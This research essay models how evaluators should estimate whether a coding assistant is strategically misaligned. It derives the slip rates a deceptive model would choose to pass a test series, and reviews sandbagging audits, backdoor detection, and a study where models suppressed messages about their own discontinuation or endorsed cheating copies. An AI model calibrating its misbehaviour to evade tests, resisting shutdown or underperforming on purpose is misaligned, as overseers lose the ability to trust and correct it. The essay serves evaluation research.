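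That leaves models whose behaviour the company has no theory for. Rothe, an economist at the London School of Economics, notes that standard expected utility theory requires a specific belief even about a non-rational opponent. Rothe's alternative allows probabilities that add up to less than 1, with the remainder representing uncertainty about what the opponent will do. Suppose the company thinks a misaligned assistant has a 70% chance of choosing the best rate for u = 0, and has no opinion about the other 30%. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment would be between 20%, if those other assistants always fail, and 36%, if they always pass. The expected number of vulnerabilities would be between 1.7 and 2.7. Kadane and Larkey would tell the company to narrow these ranges with evidence about how such models behave.

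## How do analysts of human adversaries set such priors?

Counterterrorism analysts also have to estimate what a calculating opponent will do, and in 2008 they disagreed publicly about how to do it. The dispute was over a computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built in 2006 to rank 28 biological agents by the risk each posed in a terrorist attack. DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts using this method draw an event tree, which breaks an accident into steps that each have several possible outcomes, and multiply the probabilities along a path to find how likely that path is.

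The DHS tree had 17 stages, which the National Academies list in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. At some stages the authorities might intercept the terrorists, and at others the terrorists made a decision, such as which of eight kinds of target to attack. Experts supplied probabilities for both, and the software drew the terrorists' decisions at random, much as a reactor study treats a pump failure.

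### The dispute over terrorism risk

In a 2008 review for DHS, the US National Research Council called the model's treatment of terrorists' decisions a fundamental problem. The council argued that random draws suit natural disasters, but that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans to exploit any weakness. According to another chapter of the review, the model's attack probabilities did not depend on how much harm an attack would do, although terrorists consider this when choosing targets. The council held that the probability of an adversary taking a given action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

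The council wanted DHS to calculate these probabilities from models of terrorists pursuing their own goals, and advised against using the 2006 model until DHS had corrected it. The council still kept event trees as one of the tools and saw no need for an alternative to probability theory.

DHS had asked experts for a whole distribution over the probability of each outcome. The council recommended using only the average, and showed that this would give the same results. That works when each probability applies to a single event, but it would be a mistake for slip rates. A slip rate applies to every test in a series, so a misaligned assistant is far more likely to pass them all if 1% is only the average of its possible slip rates than if the rate is known to be 1%.

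DHS answered with a technical note it had commissioned from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They accepted that terrorists adapt, but argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows. An expert can estimate how likely an attack is given today's defences, and revise that estimate when the defences change. Experts who cannot estimate the probability of a radiological attack can often still say whether it is more likely than a nuclear one. Event trees also help them by splitting a complicated question into simpler ones.

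Ezell and von Winterfeldt also reported a poll of seven leading experts on risk. Five agreed that these methods are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to keep probabilities but add other methods. The poll was about the methods in general, so it was not a defence of the 2006 model. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues repeated the argument in a paper with the same title as the note, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*.

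Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides used probabilities and were willing to combine methods. They differed on whether an expert can judge an attacker's choice directly, without working through the attacker's decision. For the coding assistant, an expert could state one prior for a plan of 1,000 tests and another for 10,000, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommend. But the expert would have to realise that a strategic model would slip about a tenth as often under the second plan. Someone who used a uniform prior for both plans would miss this.

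### When the adversary knows the assessment

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may also react to the assessment itself. In one of their examples, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen, whatever the ranking.

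A prior over slip rates can be self-defeating in a similar way if the company uses it to decide how many tests to run. Suppose the company starts with a 50% chance of misalignment and wants to expect at most one vulnerability in 10,000 tasks after release. Under a uniform prior, 98 clean tests are enough. A strategic model with this information and no payoff from honest work (u = 0) would slip on about 1% of tasks and pass all 98 tests 37% of the time. After a clean record, the company should then expect about 27 vulnerabilities instead of one.

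With a derived prior, the company would run about 2,700 tests to meet the same target. If it had judged the model's goal correctly, it could publish this number and its reasoning without making the estimate wrong, because a model that read them would still choose the slip rate the company had predicted.

Brown and Cox's main example shows that secrecy does not solve the problem. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan by 900,000 or from each by 800,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends protecting only against that plan.

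But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is then a 60% chance that he will choose B, and otherwise he will fall back on A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were accurate, but they described what the attacker knew before his research instead of what he would know when he acted. An evaluator likewise needs to estimate what a model will know about the tests when it sets its slip rate.

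Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who cannot tell what the attacker will learn should consider every set of attack probabilities that fits the known facts, then choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This is close to the method reliability engineers use when they look for the worst prior.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a more systematic method called adversarial risk analysis. Like Kadane and Larkey, they give one player a personal probability for the other's move, but they calculate that probability from the opponent's decision problem. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua present this as a response to Harsanyi's objection that such probabilities are hard to assess.

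Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Put probability distributions on the adversary's goals and beliefs.
2. Draw one set of goals and beliefs at random.
3. Find the choice that would serve that adversary best.
4. Repeat many times, and take the share of draws in which each choice comes out best as its probability.

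Each draw may give a definite answer, but the answers differ between draws, so the result is a distribution over the adversary's actions. Banks and colleagues separate the uncertainty into three parts. For the coding assistant, these are whether a given slip rate produces a slip during testing, what the assistant wants and believes, and whether it chooses by maximising its expected payoff at all. They call the last part concept uncertainty.

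Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that a hijacker belongs to one class of attacker and a 20% chance that he belongs to another, each with its own range of goals and beliefs. An attacker of the first class also tries to predict the government's decision, so the government has to model what he believes about its goals. Each side could go on modeling the other indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua stop when they run out of information, put a neutral distribution on whatever is left, and check whether that choice affects the result.

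If the company commits to its test plan and release rule, the coding assistant avoids this problem and needs only a belief about the number of tests. Suppose again that an assistant with u = 0 is equally likely to expect 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tests, while the company runs 1,000. Because there are only three possible beliefs, the company can solve each case exactly instead of drawing at random.

| Tests the assistant expects | Best slip rate | Pass probability | Share of misaligned assistants that pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks |
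|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.005% | 0.004% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 37% | 29% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 71% | 1 |

As before, the average pass probability is 42%, and an assistant with a clean record has a 30% chance of being misaligned. Among the misaligned assistants that pass, most expected 10,000 tests, but these slip so rarely that they account for only a fifth of the expected damage. Nearly all the rest comes from assistants that judged the number of tests correctly. Allowing for the chance that the assistant is aligned, the company should expect 1.1 vulnerabilities.

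The company can treat the assistant's goal in the same way. Suppose a misaligned assistant is equally likely to value every slip (u = 0) or to need only one. An assistant that needs one slip would choose a rate of 0.046%, 0.024% or 0.007%, depending on how many tests it expected, and would pass 63%, 79% or 93% of the time. Averaging over all six combinations of goal and expected number of tests gives a pass probability of 60% and a 38% chance of misalignment after a clean record. The expected damage hardly changes, at 1.0 vulnerabilities, because the assistants that are more likely to pass also slip less often.

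That leaves concept uncertainty. Rios and Rios Insua discuss an earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. They object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would certainly choose the best option. The disagreement matters little for the coding assistant. If the assistant values every slip and holds the same three beliefs about the number of tests, but chooses rates in proportion to their payoffs instead of always choosing the best one, its average pass probability falls from 42% to 36% and the expected damage falls from 1.1 vulnerabilities to 1.0. The assistant's beliefs about the number of tests matter far more. Under the proportional rule, its pass probability ranges from 0.8% if it expects 100 tests to 83% if it expects 10,000.

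### Does working through the adversary's decision improve forecasts?

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested the idea on 96 people in Spain in April 2019. The participants forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. They first gave a direct probability for each, then estimated how likely the action was to succeed and how likely success would have to be for the person to attempt it.

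The researchers combined the last two answers using four different rules. The strictest assumed that people maximise expected utility and that the participant's estimates were exactly right, so it gave the action a probability of one if the estimated chance of success was above the required level and zero if it was below. The other three gave less extreme probabilities. One was adversarial risk analysis, which allowed for errors in the participant's estimates, and another was a proportional rule like Paté-Cornell and Guikema's.

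The strict rule produced worse forecasts than the participants' direct judgements, and the other three produced better ones. Gomez and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Under all four rules, about half the forecasts scored worse than that.

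A forecast scores worse than 0.25 only if it gives the wrong outcome a probability above 50%. The four rules always favour the same outcome, because each gives a probability above 50% exactly when the estimated chance of success exceeds the required level. The three milder rules therefore beat the strict one only by being less confident. One of them always gives a probability between 27% and 73%.

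This evidence is limited, since it covers only three events and the people involved were not trying to outwit the forecasters. It still counts against putting all of a derived prior on a single slip rate, which would be equivalent to the strict rule. An evaluator who spreads the prior over several goals and beliefs will lose less if one of the estimates is wrong.

### Do people choose their violations as the models predict?

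Tax evasion offers some of the best evidence because researchers can randomize inspections. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

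The audits showed that people evade tax mainly where they are unlikely to be caught. Kleven and colleagues found that taxpayers failed to report only 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others also reported to the authority, but 37% of the income that no one else reported. Since 95% of all income was of the first kind, these rates imply that people hid about 2% of their income overall. An evaluator who knew only that average would greatly overestimate evasion on the first kind of income and greatly underestimate it on the second.

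According to a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the study attributes low overall evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. Low evasion therefore may not show that people are more honest than a model of self-interest predicts. The 37% may also be too low, because it includes only the evasion that auditors found.

Beliefs about inspection matter too. The letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. Kleven and colleagues conclude that a standard model of rational evasion can explain all their results once it distinguishes the two kinds of income. This supports basing a derived prior on the number of tests the coding assistant expects, although taxpayers, unlike the assistant, know when they are filling in a real return.

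Doping in sport is closer to the choice of a slip rate because an athlete can choose the dose. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that increases red blood cell production. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that athletes switched to very small doses after the authorities introduced tests for EPO. One indirect method of detection is the athlete biological passport, which tracks each athlete's blood over time and flags unusual changes.

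The review describes a 2011 experiment by Ashenden and colleagues that tested this strategy. Ten athletes received 20 to 30 units of EPO per kilogram of body weight twice a week for eight weeks, and the passport flagged none of them. Their total haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, rose by up to 10%, and a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level. But with only ten athletes, the result is compatible with a detection rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The researchers also took no samples after the treatment ended, when the body's response might have revealed the doping.

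The passport worked much better at larger doses. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (2019) found that the passport identified 91.3% of the cyclists who had taken EPO. The paper warns that the figure might be lower in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and the authorities don't know when they take them. An anti-doping agency that relied on the 91.3% would make the same mistake as an evaluator who assumes that a strategic model slips as often as a careless one.

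Small doses of EPO can also hide other violations. A blood transfusion lowers the production of new red cells, and the passport can reveal the drop, but a little EPO raises production again. A prior over a single slip rate cannot represent a strategy in which one violation conceals another.

Stricter testing may have reduced the amount athletes dope by more than it reduced the number who dope. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 rule violations since the passport's introduction in 2009 and describes a deterrent effect, a "putative reduced amplitude" of doping. A strategic model with u = 0 would similarly respond to more tests by slipping less often, and would pass about as often as before. But the paper treats the reduction only as likely, and its count of violations leaves out the athletes who are best at avoiding detection.

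Laboratory games can test the theory more precisely because the researchers set the payoffs. In an inspection game, a worker chooses high or low effort while an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for workers found shirking with bonuses for workers found complying. Game theory predicts that fines reduce shirking and that bonuses increase it.

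The second prediction follows from the employer's incentives. Suppose an inspection costs 8 and saves the employer a wage of 20 if the worker has shirked. The employer is then indifferent about inspecting when the worker shirks 40% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. A fine of 12, paid to the employer, makes inspections more profitable and lowers the equilibrium rate to 25%. A bonus of 12, paid by the employer whenever an inspection finds good work, makes inspections less profitable and raises the rate to 63%. An earlier version of the paper, *Inducing Good Behavior* (2010), contrasts this reasoning with the simpler idea that people respond to their own payoffs, in which case bonuses would also discourage shirking.

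In the experiment, fines reduced shirking, as both theories predict. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues report in *Bankers, beware*, a summary of the research, that bonuses did not make workers try harder. Workers therefore complied less under bonuses than the simpler theory predicts. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less than they would have without fines.

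If the company commits to its test plan, the coding assistant does not have to anticipate a reaction, as the worker does. The Danish letters are therefore a closer parallel, and in that study people adjusted in the predicted direction. These studies give an evaluator good reason to expect lower slip rates from a model that expects more tests, but little reason to trust the figure of 1/(N + 1), because none of them tested whether people find the exact optimum.

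## What do measurements of current AI models show?

Researchers can put an AI model through the same decision thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which they cannot do with a person. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports on 628,653 samples of behaviour from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model had a chance to do something the people there would have disapproved of. For example, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hold back one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. A model that reviewed the work of its own copies could recommend releasing those copies even though they had cheated. Another language model judged each sample against a written description of the misbehaviour.

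The models misbehaved in 21% of samples. The rate ranged from 5% to 51% across workplaces, and from zero to almost 100% for a single model in a single workplace.

| Model | Rate over all samples | Highest rate in one workplace | Workplaces with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 21% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 30% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22% | 89% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 99.8% | 1 |
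| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 92% | 0 |

The overall rates are only roughly comparable, because the researchers took more samples where they expected to learn more.

### Do these rates look chosen?

Most of the high rates would be poor choices for a model that wanted to pass a test. A strategic model that gains nothing from honest work (u = 0) would slip 21% of the time only if it expected about four tests, and 48% of the time only if it expected one. A model that disliked honest work (u = −0.27) would choose 21% even if it expected a very long series of tests, but it would almost never be released.

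The pattern across workplaces doesn't look strategic either. GPT-5 produced no misbehaviour in 5,309 samples from ten workplaces, including 347 in which it could have suppressed the message about its own discontinuation. All 678 cases of misbehaviour came from the eleventh workplace, where it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a security review. A strategic model would slip where it had most to gain, and GPT-5 had no obvious gain there. Järviniemi and colleagues say that confusion about the task may explain some of the cases.

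GPT-5's results also show how poorly a clean record in some workplaces can predict the slip rate in another. Its slip rate in the eleventh workplace was 30%, although the rule of three would put it below 0.06% if the first ten counted as one series of independent tests.

A more direct test is whether the rates change with factors that should affect a strategic model's choices. Järviniemi and colleagues independently varied 12 features of the workplaces, including whether a person would review the model's actions and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. A strategic model should slip less if it expects a review, and should have no reason to slip if slipping achieves nothing. The second feature had only small effects, and neither feature changed behaviour consistently in the expected direction.

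The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's goals, telling it to act independently, and telling it to avoid actions people would not want. Of the large effects from a stated goal or a conflict, 92% were increases in misbehaviour. The paper classes both as "strategic" and attributes slightly more than half of the explained variation to the six features in that class. But an obedient model would also respond to a goal in its instructions, so this share is weak evidence that models weigh their chances of being caught.

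The small effects are not conclusive. The researchers described goal conflicts at length but mentioned only briefly whether an action would work, and they don't know whether the models registered those brief mentions. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test. If a model already treats its situation as a test, telling it that someone will check its work adds little information.

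The bigger limitation is how the researchers found the misbehaviour. Their first versions of the workplaces typically produced none, so they revised them until some appeared, sometimes after about a dozen attempts. We can learn little from the resulting rates about ordinary use, or about strategic models, which would be more likely to show no misbehaviour. No misbehaviour occurred in 74 of the 253 combinations of model and workplace. The longest of these clean records, 3,611 samples from Llama 4 Scout, is still compatible with a slip rate of 0.08%, just below the rate that a model with u = 0 would choose against 1,000 tests.

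The misbehaviour the study measured therefore fits models that slip by accident much better than strategic models. An evaluator can't infer from it how likely a model with a blank record is to be strategic.

### Rates before and after release

If a model held back during tests, its slip rate should rise after release. Williams and colleagues checked for such changes, though for a different purpose. They had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

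The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate, which is the direction a strategic model would produce. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between their test software and the live product, because the prediction was also too low when GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier conversations.

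Even if that explanation is right, a model could also have noticed the differences and behaved better because of them. But the behaviour is a shortcut that would be of little use to a model with hidden aims. GPT-5.2, the model they checked for this, also discussed being tested about as rarely in simulated conversations as in real ones.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release worked about as well overall as the simulation. This result is expected if most of these rates are persistent by-products of training, and it supports estimating them from experience with earlier models.

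Both research groups also used neutral priors. Williams and colleagues smoothed their counts with the Jeffreys prior, so a category with no cases still had a rate above zero. Järviniemi and colleagues used a bell curve over the log-odds, centred on a baseline rate of about 5%. It puts about 10% of its weight on rates below 0.1%, and would give a misaligned coding assistant about an 8% chance of passing 1,000 tests. This prior is sensible for measuring the effects of a prompt, which is how they used it, but it would be far too optimistic for a strategic model, which passes 37% of the time when u = 0.

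### How close does an AI agent come to its best response?

A derived prior assumes that a strategic model can work out what serves it best. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested a similar ability in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They told the model that it was a strategic agent and would earn a fee whenever a user gave it a task. In each of two rounds, the model learned whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, then reported one of these figures to the user. The user was a computer program that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and saw the result only if it gave the model the task. Overstating its chances in the first round could therefore earn the model a fee but damage its reputation for the second.

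The agent claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In situations where it should in theory always have made that claim, it did so 72% of the time. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report in 95% of cases, but the estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the agent estimated the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. It also acted as if one failure could ruin its reputation when that reputation was secure.

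The paper also describes a separate run in which the prompt asked the agent to predict the user's decision. In this run, the agent overstated its chances on 71% of hard tasks. For each report, the researchers calculated the payoff over both rounds given how the user would really respond, and compared it with the payoff from the better of the two possible reports. In total, the agent earned 18.1% less than the better reports would have earned. About 39% of this shortfall came from predicting the user wrongly, and 61% from not choosing the report that the agent's own prediction favoured.

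The 18.1% figure is measured against the best reply to a user who knows how this agent tends to report, not against the game's equilibrium. It also depends on the prompt. Arghal and colleagues found that rewording the game changed how often the agent exaggerated and what it responded to.

An error of this size would make only a moderate difference to the result for the coding assistant. Suppose an assistant with u = 0 loses 18.1% of its best possible payoff against 1,000 tests. If it always errs on the cautious side, its slip rate is about 0.05%, it passes 61% of the time, and the chance of misalignment after a clean record is 38%. If it always errs on the bold side, these figures are about 0.18%, 17% and 15%. If it chooses at random but favours rates with higher payoffs, it passes about 30% of the time and the chance of misalignment after a clean record is 23%. For an assistant that chooses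 perfectly, that chance is 27%.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the 0.1% that a uniform prior gives. But gpt-oss-120b was told its role, its payoffs and how the user thinks. The experiment shows how well one model plays such a game when told to, but not whether any model would start playing it unprompted.

### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. A model can give a harmless reply to a prompt that might also have produced the behaviour, so the method uses each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the paper reports that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets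 larger.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that

−ln(−ln Q(n))

rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extend it. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method expects it to shrink by a third again with every further factor of ten. The one-in-10,000 prompt would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the one-in-100,000 prompt about 1 in 60.

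The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. It also relies on only ten values, so an unusual test set can make the forecasts inaccurate.

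For a strategic model, the measurement may be more useful than the forecast. If the evaluator can write down the harmful output in advance, the model's token probabilities give the chance of that output in a single pass. The evaluator could then measure a slip rate of 0.1% without ever seeing a slip, and the number of tests would hardly matter. However, a security vulnerability can take many forms, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that checking one exact output misses equivalent ones. To cover those, they drew 100 or more replies to each prompt. If the model slips equally often on every task, 100 replies to one prompt are no more informative than one reply to each of 100 prompts.

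### Searching for the tail

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2025), addresses a narrower problem. According to Jones and colleagues, its method estimates how often a model that always picks its most likely next token will produce one particular token on prompts drawn from an artificial distribution.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of whole responses and need no access to the model's internals. Their method, RARETRAP, works in stages:

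1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and score how extreme each response is.
2. Keep the most extreme 10%.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, and accept a change only if the response stays above the cut-off.
4. Repeat with the new set until enough responses reach the target.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 30% of the responses reach the target after three stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

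The researchers looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for endless repetition. Their estimates took between 200 and 3,700 queries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated a chance of about 0.034% of an over-long response. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 queries to find ten such responses, whereas RARETRAP used 3,700. In the four cases where the researchers also ran ordinary sampling, the average results agreed.

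These figures do not measure how often the behaviours occur in real use, because the prompts are strings of tokens generated with the help of a second model. Changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. RARETRAP also requires a behaviour that varies by degree, such as response length, where a 5,000-token response is a step towards a 20,000-token one. Vulnerabilities in code do not meet this requirement, because a program without one is no sign that the next will have one.

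Eshra and colleagues made the open-weight models always pick the most likely next token, as Wu and Hilton do. A model that chose at random to slip on 0.1% of tasks would behave well almost every time under this setting, because behaving well is always its most likely choice. Such methods can find prompts that reliably trigger misbehaviour, but they are also poorly suited to a model that randomises.

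In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compare ways of producing examples of behaviours that a response either shows or doesn't. They drew a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used them to set 21 tasks with behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The probabilities of these behaviours ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. To succeed, a method must produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, which means making the rarest behaviours about 10,000 times more common.

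Producing unrealistic examples is easy. A model told to swear will swear, but not in the way it occasionally would without the instruction. Evaluators need realistic examples to estimate the original probability, because they have to correct for how much more likely their method made each one. Xun and colleagues found no method that produced realistic examples with little compute. Prompting stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on genuine examples matched prompting after about a million runs, but it required first finding those examples by ordinary sampling. The methods did even worse on two behaviours that only a language model could recognise, so they are unlikely to do better on subtle sabotage.

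### What better search does to the chosen rate

Suppose a search method makes each test k times as likely to reveal a slip, which has the same effect as running k times as many tests. A strategic model with u = 0 that does not expect this passes with a probability of about

e^(−k)

A model that expects the search divides its slip rate by k and still passes 37% of the time.

With 10,000 tasks after release, a model that needs to slip only once has a 9% chance of passing despite an unexpected tenfold improvement, compared with about 1 in 22,000 for the model with u = 0.

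The value of k depends on where the model slips. If it slips at the same rate everywhere, searching for risky tasks doesn't help and k is 1. But a model that slips mostly on its most valuable opportunities is easier to catch. The assistant that slips on 10% of sensitive tasks, which make up 1% of its work, would have practically no chance of passing if the company drew all 1,000 tests from those tasks. If the assistant foresaw this, it would slip on only about 0.1% of sensitive tasks, but it could slip on every ordinary task because none would be tested. The company therefore has to keep testing ordinary tasks too.

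### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden tendency into a model and another team tries to find it. Investigators can then check the findings against a known answer, which they can never do with a real model. But the first team decides how often the tendency appears, and it might not choose the rate that a strategic model would.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately underperform. A red team built the underperformance into the models, along with a password that switched it off. The rules required the password to raise a model's score on at least one evaluation by at least 10 percentage points, a difference that had to be statistically significant with 100 samples. This ensured that there was an effect to find, but it also excluded rare behaviour. A strategic model would have good reason to underperform by too little for 100 samples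 to reveal. The paper calls its models an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance.

*AuditBench* (2026) includes a prompt stating that the model definitely has a planted quirk and asking the AI investigator to identify it. The investigator therefore starts with a 100% prior that the model has a quirk, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a model that has none.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows that false positives can be a serious problem. Its AI auditor read a model's answers and could conclude that the model had no quirk. After 50 answers to direct questions, it correctly identified the planted quirk 62% of the time, averaged over 14 quirks. But it cleared an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk only 8% of the time, usually claiming to have found a hidden goal of maximising user engagement. Under those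 conditions, a verdict of "quirk" with no further detail multiplies the odds that a model has a quirk by at most 1.09, even if the auditor never misses a real one. With two other prompts, it cleared the ordinary model about half the time, which raises the limit to roughly 2.

Two recent methods do not require waiting for the behaviour to appear on its own. One of them, described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), retrains a restricted part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviour without the context that normally triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other auditing techniques.

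*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks prompts by how unusual a model's internal activity is on each one. In one test, the method identified multiple-choice questions as where a model was deliberately underperforming, without using any of its answers. For models with a hidden trigger, the paper finds that the method detects the model's check for the trigger, not the behaviour that follows. This could help against a model that rarely slips, because such a model might have to make the same check on every task. The method still needs prompts that resemble the trigger, and a person has to work out what the highest-ranked ones have in common.
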